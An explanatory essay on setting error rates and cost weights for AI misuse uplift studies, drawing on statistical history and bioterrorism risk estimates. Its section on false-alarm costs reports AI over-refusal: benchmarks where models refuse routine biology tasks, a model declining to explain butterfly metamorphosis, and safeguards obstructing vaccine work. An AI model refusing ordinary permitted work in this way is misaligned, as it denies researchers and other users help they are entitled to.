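# Choosing false-positive and false-negative rates for studies of AI misuse uplift

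## What an uplift study tests and the two ways it can be wrong

An uplift study measures how much an AI model increases people's ability to carry out a harmful task, compared with the tools they already have, mainly internet search. This increase is called uplift. Most such studies concern biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, where the worry is that a model could let novices do what used to require an expert. Researchers can't let volunteers build a weapon, so they use substitute tasks, such as writing a plan or carrying out a harmless laboratory procedure that requires the same skills.

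The studies differ widely in size and outcome. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists those with human participants since 2023. They include a 2024 exercise with 15 red teams (groups that play the attacker), a trial by the AI developer Anthropic with 30 experts, an Anthropic laboratory trial with 8 people, and a 2026 study in which 57 novices working at a computer were about four times as accurate with AI models as without. The 15-team exercise and the 30-expert trial both found "no significant uplift". How reassuring that result is depends on how likely the study was to detect uplift if it existed, which the researchers largely determine before the study begins.

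### A trial with 160 people

In a hypothetical trial, organisers recruit 160 people with no laboratory training and randomly assign them to two groups, or arms, of 80. One arm may use the internet, and the other may also use an AI model. Because assignment is random, any other difference between the arms is due to chance. Everyone attempts the same laboratory task, and assessors record who completes it. Sixteen people succeed in the internet arm (20%) and 26 in the model arm (32.5%). The uplift ratio, U, is the model arm's success rate divided by the internet arm's, here about 1.6. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 2 means that the model doubles the success rate.

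The ten extra successes could be due to the model or to chance in who was assigned to which arm. To decide, researchers usually start from a **null hypothesis**, an assumption they keep unless the data count strongly enough against it. The conventional null is that the model gives no uplift. The **p-value** is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null were true. For 26 successes against 16, it is about 3.6% if only gaps in the model's favour count (a **one-sided test**) and about 7.2% if equally large gaps in either direction count (a **two-sided test**). In the 15-team exercise it was 64%, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more often than not. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null is true.

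Before the trial, the researchers fix a threshold, **α**. If the p-value falls below it, they reject the null and call the result "statistically significant". If the model gives no uplift, a one-sided test with α at 5% will lead them to announce uplift in 5% of trials. That mistake is a false positive, or type I error. A two-sided test at 5% reserves half of α for the possibility that the model makes people worse at the task, so its false positive rate for uplift is only 2.5%. With 26 successes against 16, the invented trial is significant at 5% on a one-sided test but not on a two-sided one.

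The opposite mistake is a miss (false negative, type II error), in which the model gives uplift but the trial fails to detect it. The probability of a miss is **β**, and **power**, the probability of detecting the uplift, is 1 − β. Neither can be calculated without specifying the size of the uplift, since a model that multiplies the success rate by five is much easier to detect than one that raises it by a tenth. For a safety study, the natural choice is the smallest uplift of concern, U\*, which is the smallest that would justify a different decision about the model. If U\* is a doubling of the success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial with 80 people per arm and a two-sided test at 5% has a power of 79% by the standard approximation, so it would miss an uplift of that size about one time in five.

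These figures are close to what researchers have assumed in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of novices doing laboratory work with AI models or with the internet only. The researchers planned on success rates in the core sequence of tasks of 40.4% with AI models and 18.8% with the internet only. They later recalculated the power using the internet arm's actual success rate. The trial had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, roughly the planned effect, and about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

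A **confidence interval** is the range of uplifts that the data do not rule out at a chosen level. If a trial were repeated many times, 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. For the invented result, the 95% interval for U runs from about 0.95 to 2.8. It includes 1, meaning no uplift, which is why the two-sided test was not significant. It also includes 2, so the data do not rule out a doubling.

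The **minimum detectable effect** is the smallest true uplift that a trial would detect with a stated power. With 80 people per arm, a 20% success rate in the internet arm and a two-sided test at 5%, the minimum detectable effect is about 20 percentage points at 80% power and about 26 points at 95% power. For the same number of participants, raising the power raises the minimum detectable effect. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether AI agents that operate computers leak private information, includes the same calculation for its own data. With 117 cases per arm, it could detect differences of 11.7 points at "the conventional 80%" and 14.8 points at 95%.

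### Why one error rate rises when the other falls

If the invented trial were run thousands of times with a useless model, the gaps between the arms would form a bell curve centered around zero. With a model that doubles success, the curve would be centered around 20 points. With only 80 people per arm, the two curves overlap, and the threshold falls somewhere in the overlap. A gap above the threshold is a false alarm if the model is useless, and a gap below it is a miss if the model is dangerous. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

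| False-alarm rate α (one-sided) | Successes needed with the model, if 16 of 80 succeed without it | Probability β of missing a doubling from 20% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 33% |
| 2.5% (same threshold as two-sided 5%) | 27 | 21% |
| 5% | 26 | 13% |
| 10% | 23 | 6% |
| 20% | 21 | 2% |

Each added point of false alarms removes fewer misses as α rises. Raising α from 1% to 5% adds four points of false alarms and removes twenty points of misses, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds ten points and removes four. Lakens and Maier (2025) find the same pattern in *Introduction to JustifyAlpha*, a guide to software for choosing α. In their example, a trial compares average scores with 64 people per arm and a medium-sized effect, and α of 3.3%, 5% and 10% gives β of about 25%, 20% and 12%.

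To lower both rates at once, researchers must narrow the bell curves, which takes more participants or a less noisy measure of success. Cohen (1992) describes power analysis as using the relationships among four quantities: sample size, α, effect size and power. Any three determine the fourth. Once a team has set its α, the uplift it wants to detect and a budget that fixes its sample size, it has also set its false-negative rate, even if nobody has calculated it.

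### Where 5% and 20% come from

The two conventional rates have separate origins, about forty years apart. Researchers began using a fixed cutoff to rule out chance around 1900, according to *On the origins of the .05 level of statistical significance*, but the British statistician Ronald Fisher was the first to formally state the 5% criterion. He chose it for convenience. In a bell-shaped distribution, one result in twenty falls more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, which is nearly two, and his 1925 textbook used two as the limit. A year later he wrote that anyone who found one in twenty too lax could use one in fifty or one in a hundred, in a passage reproduced in the quotation collection *On Significance (-1949)* (2024). By 1929 he was describing the level as "arbitrary, but convenient", according to *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023), a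 post on a Columbia University statistics blog.

Fisher proposed ignoring results that fell short of the significance threshold, but he did not think a single significant result established a fact. He considered a fact established only when a properly designed experiment "rarely fails" to reach significance. His tests compared the data with the null hypothesis without stating an alternative, so they had no false-negative rate (β). In 1925 he wrote that a small real effect would "escape notice" if there were too few data, and that changing the standard of significance would not fix this.

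Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), used the threshold for a different purpose. They doubted that a test could show whether a particular hypothesis was true. They proposed instead a rule for when to reject or accept a hypothesis, chosen so that its user would not be wrong too often over many decisions. Such a rule can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one, and their theory addresses both errors by fixing the rate of the first and looking for the test that minimizes the second. They gave no general answer on how to weigh the two errors. They compared the question to whether convicting an innocent man is worse than acquitting a guilty one, which depends on the punishment and on the danger to the community. Mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but the balance "must be left to the investigator". Later writers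 have sometimes credited them with the 5% level, but the example they gave in that passage was one in a hundred.

Neyman (1957), in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, objected to the "automatism" of applying one fixed significance level everywhere. He argued that the level should vary with circumstances, including the consequences of each error and the power of the test. He suggested 0.1% where a false rejection would be grave. In other cases, a 1% level might leave less than an even chance of detecting an important falsehood, and relaxing it to 2% or 5% might raise that chance to 80%. He added that people reasonably act against their own beliefs when the stakes call for it, as he did when he bought accident insurance despite being firmly convinced that his aeroplane would not crash.

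The same paper warns about non-significant results. Fisher had tested whether 33 families of a small crustacean all had the same ratio of black to red eyes, found no significant difference, and concluded that "effectively all the families agree". Before accepting that conclusion, Neyman wanted to know how much it would matter to be wrong and how probable a non-significant result would be if the families did differ to an important degree. If that probability was large, the experiment was too small to support a definite attitude.

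Few researchers in psychology made that check, and Jacob Cohen set out to change this, as Arslan and Zenker (2024) recount in *Cohen's Convention, the Seriousness of Errors, and the Body of Knowledge in Behavioral Science*. His 1962 survey had found an average power of 18% for detecting small effects, so the usual study would miss a small effect about four times in five. In 1965 he proposed a default power of 80% for investigators with no other basis for choosing. This set β, the chance of a miss, at 20%, four times the 5% already in use for α, because Cohen guessed that a false alarm was generally about four times as serious as a miss.

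To show the arithmetic behind the guess, Lakens and Maier imagine 2,000 studies, half of effects that exist and half of effects that do not. At the conventional rates, these studies produce 50 false alarms and 200 misses, so the two kinds of error do equal total damage if each false alarm does four times the damage of a miss. These rates do not necessarily minimize the overall damage, which takes a separate calculation. In an uplift study with a two-sided test, the ratio is higher than Cohen's figure suggests, because only half of the 5% consists of false alarms about uplift. The rates are then 2.5% and 20%, a ratio of eight to one.

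Cohen called the number "arbitrary but reasonable", said that he would have no serious quarrel with a factor of three or five, or even two or six, and deplored the slavish use of 5%. In a later edition of his handbook (quoted in a blog post on choosing α by the psychologist Daniel Lakens), he hoped that researchers would ignore the 80% whenever their own subject gave them a better basis for choosing a value. He also had a practical reason for the figure, since much higher power would require samples that most investigators could not afford. Arslan and Zenker accept that this explains why the figure settled at 80%, but not that it justifies the figure.

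### What the ordering protects

Cohen wrote that his ranking of the two errors "accords with the conventional scientific view", in which finding something that is not there is worse than failing to find something that is. Arslan and Zenker reconstruct the reasoning behind this view. A false positive in ordinary research gets published and stays in the literature, where other people cite it and build on it, until somebody corrects it. A miss mostly goes unpublished, so it adds nothing false, and another team can still discover the effect. On this view, a strict α reduces the number of spurious findings in the literature but delays some true ones. Arslan and Zenker doubt that this trade-off has served behavioural science even by its own standard, since at 80% power one in five attempts to repeat a true finding will fail, and actual power has been lower still.

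That reasoning depends on a miss doing little harm and being easy to correct later. Arslan and Zenker give cases where neither is true. Wrongly concluding that an aircraft engine has no serious defect is a worse mistake than grounding a sound engine. Someone wrongly cleared of a dangerous infection goes out and spreads it, while someone wrongly flagged stays home unnecessarily. People use both tests to decide what to do, not to add to the literature, so an error does harm through the actions that follow from it.

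An uplift study is like the engine and the infection test in this respect. Its result can affect whether a company releases a model and with what safeguards, and a company that relies on a false negative may release a dangerous capability long before anyone repeats the study. The strict α was designed to keep false findings out of journals, which is at most a side benefit here. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposed framework for measuring harmful uplift, calls for such studies to reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science. Cohen meant his convention of 80% power for investigators who had nothing better to go on, which leaves room for a different choice.

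## Deciding what depends on the result and what each error would cost

Before choosing error rates, a team needs to know what the developer will do with the study's result. The developer may release the model without safeguards, release it with safeguards such as filters that block dangerous biological questions, delay the release, or pay for more tests. An error does harm only by changing that choice. If a developer has already decided to switch on its filters because the model did well on a written virology exam, a false negative in the trial does no harm, because the filters will be on anyway. A false negative also changes nothing if the developer would release the model without safeguards even after a positive result, though such a developer would have little reason to run the trial.

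In the simplest useful case, the developer releases the model with safeguards if the result is positive and without them otherwise. A false negative then gives attackers months of unfiltered access to a model that helps them, while a false positive keeps unnecessary filters on the model for months.

### The cost of a miss

The expected harm from a false negative is the product of four factors: the probability per year of an attack that would not have happened without the model, the deaths expected from such an attack, the years until someone corrects the error, and the share of the harm that safeguards would have prevented. Filters are imperfect, so the last factor excludes harm they would not have prevented.

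With invented numbers, an added probability of 0.1% a year, 1,000,000 deaths, half a year and a share of one half give 250 expected deaths. This is an average, because the error has a 1 in 4,000 chance of leading to a million deaths and otherwise leads to none. Changing one factor at a time gives the following results.

| Factor | Starting value | With a lower value | With a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
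| Added probability of an attack per year | 0.1% | 0.01%: 25 deaths | 1%: 2,500 deaths |
| Deaths per attack | 1,000,000 | 10,000: 2.5 deaths | 10,000,000: 2,500 deaths |
| Time until correction | 6 months | 1 month: 42 deaths | 2 years: 1,000 deaths |
| Share that safeguards would avert | 50% | 10%: 50 deaths | 90% : 450 deaths |

A developer can influence the last two factors by testing again sooner or building better filters. It has little control over the first two, and estimates of them differ far more.

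Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the expected deaths from one kind of attack, in which an individual or a group of up to five people tries to start an epidemic. His model multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would not be stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. He then supposes that a trial finds that AI raises from 1% to 11% the share of science and engineering graduates who can do the laboratory work, and that AI also helps them with planning. In that scenario, without new safeguards, the model's estimate of the yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

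If a study missed that uplift for half a year, and safeguards would have averted half of the added harm, the miss would result in about 3,000 additional expected deaths. Righetti also asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) for estimates. Their combined medians, 2,000 deaths a year without the AI and 8,000 with it, imply about 1,500 additional deaths from the miss. The experts' medians alone, 5,000 and 7,000, imply about 500. Subtracting the medians gives only a rough figure, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference.

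The medians agree more closely than the individual answers do. On several factors, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. The reviewers had also read Righetti's draft before answering, which probably pulled them towards his numbers. He considers the evidence strongest on how many trained people there are and how deadly past epidemics were, and weakest on how many people would try and whether a known virus would spread. The answers clustered around two views on whether a design capable of causing an epidemic already exists, and he gave the survey little weight on that question. The median superforecaster's range for how many graduates would try went up to one person in a million per year, about three times the top of Righetti's range. The uncertainty also grows as the factors are multiplied together. The reviewers' typical range covered a factor of about 10 for the number of actors, 100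 for the yearly risk of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

An uplift trial helps estimate only one of these factors, the share of people who could do the work. In Righetti's model, raising that share alone to 10% among graduates leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising willingness alone to one in a million leaves them below 33,000. Raising both takes them above 100,000. More people might also try if an AI model were known to make the work easier, and a trial with law-abiding volunteers can't measure that.

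Righetti's figures probably underestimate the total cost, because they leave out larger groups, states, and weapons such as anthrax. They also appear to be medians of simulated distributions, and a few enormous epidemics pull the average above the median. Multiplying his central values for probability and deaths gives about 22,500 added deaths a year instead of 12,000. However, some experts regard the whole discussion as speculative. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges that the company's staff debate how large the risk is and whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully. A single cost figure would hide this uncertainty, so a team does better to calculate with both a low and a high estimate and see whether the decision changes.

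### Hosted models and released weights

How long an error lasts depends heavily on how the model is released. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can tighten its filters as soon as a later study finds uplift. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can keep a copy and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

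In the invented example, suppose that a published model stays useful to attackers for three years and that withholding the weights would have prevented all of the added harm. The expected deaths from a miss rise from 250 to 3,000. The harm continues until the model stops giving attackers an advantage, perhaps because defences have improved or other freely available tools have caught up. If an equally capable model is already in circulation, publishing another adds little harm, and a miss is correspondingly less serious.

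A false positive is easier to undo than a false negative, since a developer that held back its weights can publish them a year later. This is a reason to demand stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before hosting the same model.

A post published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, bases a testing schedule on the same distinction. Its author helped run the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, which cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models during the trial. He therefore proposes large trials perhaps twice a year, with quicker tests for each model in between. For a hosted model, he argues, a few months at somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, because the developer can still tighten the safeguards. He does not apply this argument to releases that nobody can roll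 back, or to cases where the stakes between trials are too high. Even a hosted release is only partly reversible, though, because later safeguards cannot remove knowledge that users have already gained.

### The cost of a false alarm

Needless safeguards waste researchers' time when filters refuse legitimate questions. They also require engineering work and may delay the release. The hardest loss to see is defensive research that never happens, such as work on vaccines and treatments.

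Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100,000 biologists use a model, that needless filters waste two hours of each biologist's time a month, and that the developer takes six months to discover its mistake. At $60 an hour, the loss is $72 million. Righetti values each death averted at about $8.75 million, a figure from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. At that value, the miss with 250 expected deaths costs about $2.2 billion, roughly thirty times as much. The false alarm could do as much harm as the miss if it also held up defensive work. If the filters caused a six-month delay to a treatment that saves 500 people a year, the false alarm would also lead to 250 deaths.

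How many hours biologists lose is uncertain, because recent tests of biological safeguards give very different refusal rates. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. One asked for small proteins that bind a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. Across 16 combinations of model and software, between 7% and 74% of attempts ended in a refusal. The researchers, who work mainly at American Wetware and LatchBio, ran the tests on LatchBio's platform. They chose tasks rich in words such as "pathogen" and do not claim that an ideal system would accept every one. Their figures show what can happen to a biologist who works near sensitive topics, but probably overstate how often the average biologist is refused.

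SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* (2026) describes a test with 144 questions that models should always answer, some on ordinary biology and some close to the boundary of dangerous topics. It reports that most of the 52 models tested answered the large majority of these questions, and that strengthening refusals on dangerous topics does not necessarily increase refusals elsewhere. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models given identical prompts. Those rates combine harmless prompts with borderline and dual-use ones (usable for good or harm), so they do not measure needless refusals.

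*RefusalBench* is more informative about how well refusals separate risky prompts from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 separated them best but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's separation score fell by 65% from earlier versions, with no improvement in catching dual-use prompts, which suggests that the added caution fell largely on legitimate work. Wintermute and colleagues similarly found that nearly all their configurations refused routine tasks more often than tasks with a hazard hidden in an attached file. Most refusals came from filters that blocked the request before the model could reason about it. A filter that reacts to vocabulary makes a false alarm more harmful and averts less harm when the model really is dangerous.

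Individual reports show what these rates mean in practice. In July 2026, users complained that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would not explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). The model's on-screen notice called the safeguards "intentionally broad" and said they let Anthropic offer more advanced capabilities sooner. Anthropic had thus accepted more refusals so that it could release those capabilities earlier. A year before, it had described its filters as blocking "a narrow class" of information. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher who answered the Nigerian government's call for a Lassa fever vaccine describes running into safeguards while using AI systems to help design one. Hindering vaccine research could do more harm than many wasted hours,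 though a single account cannot show how common such cases are.

Users who are refused can often get an answer from another model. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing clinical samples, while four leading open-weight models answered it. A molecular biologist graded the best of those answers above the one from the older Claude Opus 5. This was one question, but where a good substitute exists, a refused user loses only the time it takes to switch. If the substitute would help an attacker equally well, the refusal also protects less, so both errors do less harm.

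Only some of this counts against a false alarm. When a model does give dangerous uplift, refused research is a result of a correct decision. The harm from a false alarm is the burden of safeguards the model did not need, minus whatever the developer would have spent anyway. The METR post estimates that recent filters took teams of engineers months to build, and advises companies to build them before a trial shows the need, partly so that they can reduce needless refusals through use. At a company that follows this advice, a false alarm adds little engineering work.

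A false positive is also likely to be corrected sooner than a false negative, unless the developer ignores complaints or the main loss is research that nobody started. Biologists notice at once when a model refuses their requests, and they complain in public, whereas a false negative may go undetected until another study or an attack reveals it.

### Setting the smallest uplift of concern

These costs determine U\*, the uplift at which the harm that safeguards avert equals what they cost. Suppose that the added probability of an attack grows in proportion to U − 1, and that a doubling of success (U = 2) adds 0.1% a year, as in the invented example. Over six months, safeguards then avert 250 × (U − 1) expected deaths and cost $72 million, the equivalent of about 8 deaths, so U\* is about 1.03. If a doubling adds only 0.001% a year, U\* is about 4.3.

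On the first assumption, almost any uplift justifies safeguards. No trial of realistic size could detect an improvement of 3%, so the developer should switch the filters on without waiting for a trial. On the second assumption, a trial could show whether the filters are justified. The two assumed probabilities differ by a factor of 100, which is about the width of the range that Righetti's reviewers typically gave for epidemic risk. A team that sets U\* at whatever uplift its budget allows it to detect has skipped this step, and its result may not affect any decision.

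*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives an uplift (U) of 5 or more as an example of an effect large enough to matter for safety. Anthropic used two thresholds in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a public report on the model's tests and safeguards). In a trial of plans for acquiring biological weapons, it judged that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. A result between the two would be inconclusive.

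The value of 5 in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* thus matches the level at which Anthropic would have considered the danger established. But U\* should be the smallest uplift that changes the decision, and for Anthropic that was below 5. Opus 4 scored 2.53, under both thresholds, but Anthropic still found the result too close to rule out danger and turned on stronger safeguards. A study designed only to detect a fivefold uplift could easily miss a 2.8-fold uplift.

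A ratio also needs a baseline. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 11% is an uplift of 11 and a rise from 20% to 30% is an uplift of 1.5, but both make ten more people in every hundred capable. Where the unaided group does well, a high threshold may be impossible to reach. In Anthropic's trial, the group without Claude scored 25% on average, so even perfect plans from the group using Claude would have given a ratio of only 4. The ratio could have crossed a threshold of 2.8, which required an average of 70%, but not one of 5. The scores also measured the quality of written plans, and Anthropic called such trials much weaker proxies for real attacks. Doubling a plan's score may not double the number of people who could carry it out. A team should therefore state U\* along with the outcome it applies to and the success rate it expects without the model.

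### Who should set the weights

All these calculations require assigning values to deaths and to lost research, and philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether scientists should do this. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), argued that they cannot avoid it. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison requires more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. By the same reasoning, researchers who announce that a model gives no dangerous uplift have already judged what risk of missing a real uplift is acceptable, even if they only copied the conventional 20% false-negative rate.

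Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who must act. He pointed out that one hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes. A doctor about to vaccinate a child and a vet about to vaccinate a monkey both want to know whether the vaccine contains live polio virus, but no single standard of proof suits both. Similarly, a company that hosts a model behind filters and a company about to publish a model's weights could read the same uplift trial and reasonably act differently. On Jeffrey's view, the researchers should tell both companies how probable it is that the uplift exceeds 2.8, or any other value the companies care about.

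Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability, so the scientist still has to make a value judgment. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it, and this abstract disagreement is hard to settle.

Heather Douglas made the problem more concrete in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which examined studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists looking at the same liver slides had disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes a false alarm more likely and a miss less likely. Scientists must make such choices before they can calculate any probability, so the probability they give a decision-maker already reflects a trade-off between the two errors. Uplift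 studies also have many borderline cases. An assessor must decide whether a plan with one serious gap counts as a success, and Deloitte, which graded Anthropic's trials, revised its scoring rubric between rounds.

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but may not substitute for evidence. By that standard, a researcher may demand stronger evidence that a model is safe because missing a real danger could kill many people, but may not use a launch date as a reason to conclude that the model is safe.

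Jeffrey's proposal still works for the large choices that researchers can foresee. The person responsible for the release can fix U\* and the costs before the trial, and the researchers can publish their rules for borderline cases and show how the result changes under stricter and looser ones. It matters who sets the costs because the two errors harm different people. The developer bears much of the cost of a false alarm, in engineering, delay and annoyed customers, while most of the people killed as a result of a miss would have had no say in the release. A developer that sets the costs alone has a financial reason to set the cost of a miss too low.

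## Turning costs and prior beliefs into error rates

To choose α and β, a team needs the estimated cost of each error and a prior probability, π, which is how likely the team thinks it is before the trial that the model gives dangerous uplift. Missing dangerous uplift matters less if such uplift is very unlikely to exist. The team can use the costs and π to find the error rates with the lowest average cost.

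### Deriving the cut-off

The simplest calculation allows only two possibilities: either the model gives no uplift, or it gives uplift of size U\*. A false alarm happens when the model is useless (probability 1 − π) and the trial misleads (probability α). A miss happens when the model is dangerous (probability π) and the trial fails to detect it (probability β). The expected loss is therefore

(1 − π) × α × C_false alarm + π × β × C_miss

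Treating every dangerous uplift as exactly U\* overstates the number of misses, because larger uplifts are easier to detect. C_miss should be an average that includes those larger uplifts, because at exactly U\* safeguards cost as much as the harm they avert. Aisbett (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, replaces the two possibilities with a range of effect sizes, but warns that this range may be even harder to estimate than a single probability.

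Dividing the expected loss by π × C_miss leaves kα + β, where k is the weight ratio:

k = (1 − π) × C_false alarm ÷ (π × C_miss)

A percentage point of α causes as much expected damage as a percentage point of β when k = 1, and a tenth as much when k = 0.1. The costs and the prior affect the choice only through k, so doubling the cost of a miss has the same effect as doubling the prior odds of dangerous uplift.

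The team needs the cut-off that minimises kα + β. The calculation is easier if the team measures the gap between the two arms in standard errors, where one standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in that gap. The bell curve for a useless model is then centred on zero, and the curve for an uplift of U\* is centred on a larger number, δ.

Raising the cut-off slightly removes false alarms in proportion to the height of the first curve at that point, and adds misses in proportion to the height of the second. The change is worthwhile as long as k times the first height exceeds the second. At the best cut-off, c, the two are equal, so the second curve is exactly k times as high as the first. For bell curves of equal width, the ratio of the heights is e^(δc − δ²/2). Setting this equal to k and solving for c gives

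c = δ/2 + ln(k)/δ

where ln is the natural logarithm. If k is 1, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off lies halfway between the two centres. If k is below 1, the logarithm is negative and the cut-off moves towards zero, or past it.

In other words, the developer should add safeguards whenever the observed gap is at least k times as probable under dangerous uplift as under no uplift. At k = 0.1, it should add them unless the gap is more than ten times as probable under no uplift as under dangerous uplift. *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels* (2013) derives the same rule without assuming bell curves. According to the review *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024), the statisticians Savage and Lindley were the first to propose minimizing a weighted average of the two error rates. Another statistician, DeGroot, argued in 1975 that this was more reasonable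 than Neyman and Pearson's procedure of fixing α and then minimizing β.

### The best rates for one design

A one-sided test with α at 5% and β at 20% has a δ of about 2.49, the sum of 1.645 (the cut-off for 5%) and 0.842 (the further distance that leaves 20% of the second curve below the cut-off). If U\* is a doubling of the success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial with about 64 people per arm has roughly these error rates, and one standard error is about 8 percentage points.

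The table shows the best cut-off for this design at different values of k. The last three columns give the expected loss on a scale where 100 is the loss from never adding safeguards. "No study" means either always adding safeguards or never adding them, whichever has the lower expected loss.

| k | Gap between arms that triggers safeguards | Best α | Best β | Loss at best cut-off | Loss at 5% and 20% | Loss with no study |
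|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.5 points | 3.6% | 25% | 39 | 40 | 100 |
| 2.7 | 13.2 points | 5% | 20% | 34 | 34 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 points | 11% | 11% | 21 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 points | 38% | 1.5% | 5.3 | 20.5 | 10 |
| 0.01 | −4.9 points | 73% | 0.1% | 0.8 | 20 | 1 |

The conventional pair of error rates is optimal only if k is about 2.7. At k = 0.01 the cut-off is negative, so the developer should add safeguards even if people with the model did slightly worse than people without it. A dangerous model would produce a gap below zero only about 0.6% of the time. But a gap of exactly zero is only about 22 times as probable under no uplift as under a doubling, and at this k a miss weighs a hundred times as much as a false alarm, so a gap of zero still justifies adding safeguards.

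In the previous section's invented example, missing a doubling costs about thirty times as much as a false alarm. If the team also thinks a doubling is as likely as no uplift, k is about 0.03, and the best choice is a false-positive rate of 55% and a false-negative rate of 0.5%. The conventional rates would be best at those costs only if the team put the probability of a doubling at 1.2%.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that a miss is worse than a false alarm and recommends at least 95% power with α at 5%. At 95% power, a one-sided test has both error rates at 5%, which by the same arithmetic is optimal only at k = 1. If a miss costs thirty times as much as a false alarm, k is 1 only when the prior probability of dangerous uplift is about 3%.

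The k for which a 5% threshold is optimal also changes with the size of the trial. In a trial four times as large as the one in the table, δ is twice as big and that k is about 0.015. So a team that always uses 5% acts as if false alarms mattered more than misses in its small trials and far less in its large ones, although the consequences of each error are the same in both.

### Whether the study is worth running

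At k = 0.1, a developer that acts on the conventional test loses about twice as much, on average, as one that adds safeguards without running a study. At k = 0.01, it loses about twenty times as much. The conventional test misses one in five dangerous models, and at these values of k, the losses from those misses exceed what the developer saves by not adding safeguards to harmless models. The conventional test is better than no study only if k is between about 0.21 and 16.

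With the better cut-offs, the same trial cuts the expected loss from 10 to 5.3 at k = 0.1, and from 1 to 0.8 at k = 0.01. When misses matter this much, the developer would add safeguards without any evidence, so a trial can help only by giving it a reason to leave them off. The most any study can save is therefore the loss from needless safeguards.

In the invented example, with even odds, adding safeguards without a study has an expected loss of $36 million, half the $72 million cost of needless filters. A trial of the size in the table, with the best cut-off, lowers the expected loss to about $25 million. That $11 million saving exceeds the $1.9 million cost of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, though waiting a year for the answer would offset much of the saving. Acting on the conventional test would raise the expected loss to about $218 million.

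People outside AI have also decided to act without convincing evidence. Lakens (2019) describes a cost-benefit analysis by Field and colleagues of whether to intervene when a koala population may be declining. The best α was 1, so managers should always assume a decline and intervene. He also describes hearing from an official who helped decide which therapies the German healthcare system would cover. The system accepted a psychotherapy with weak evidence because it cost little, had almost no risk, and was used where patients had no good alternative, such as in prisons. In both cases, acting unnecessarily was a less serious mistake than failing to act. That may not be true of AI safeguards that delay vaccine research.

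### Minimizing the loss and balancing the errors

With Cohen's four-to-one weights, the two kinds of error do equal damage at the conventional rates. Choosing rates that make the damage equal is called balancing. Minimizing means choosing the rates with the smallest combined damage, which usually differ from the balanced rates.

Lakens and Maier compute both for a two-sided test with 64 people per arm and an effect of half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). They assume an effect is as likely as no effect, except in the last row.

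| Weights | Method | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Minimize | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| Equal | Balance | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| False alarm four times as costly | Minimize | 3.3% | 25.2% |
| False alarm four times as costly | Balance | 5.0% | 19.9% |
| An effect four times as likely as none | Minimize | 24.6% | 4.8% |

Only balancing reproduces Cohen's figures. With equal weights, minimizing leads to 222 errors in 2,000 studies, compared with 250 at the conventional rates. The last row would be the same if a miss were four times as bad as a false alarm and the two hypotheses were equally likely. This follows from the formula for the weighted error rate in *Introduction to Justifying Alpha Levels* (Lakens and Caldwell, 2025), because the cost weight and the prior odds affect the minimizing rates only through their ratio, k.

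These examples use two-sided tests, but an uplift study meant only to find out whether the model helps should use a one-sided test. With the same 64 people per arm, the same effect and equal weights, a one-sided test lowers both error rates to about 8%.

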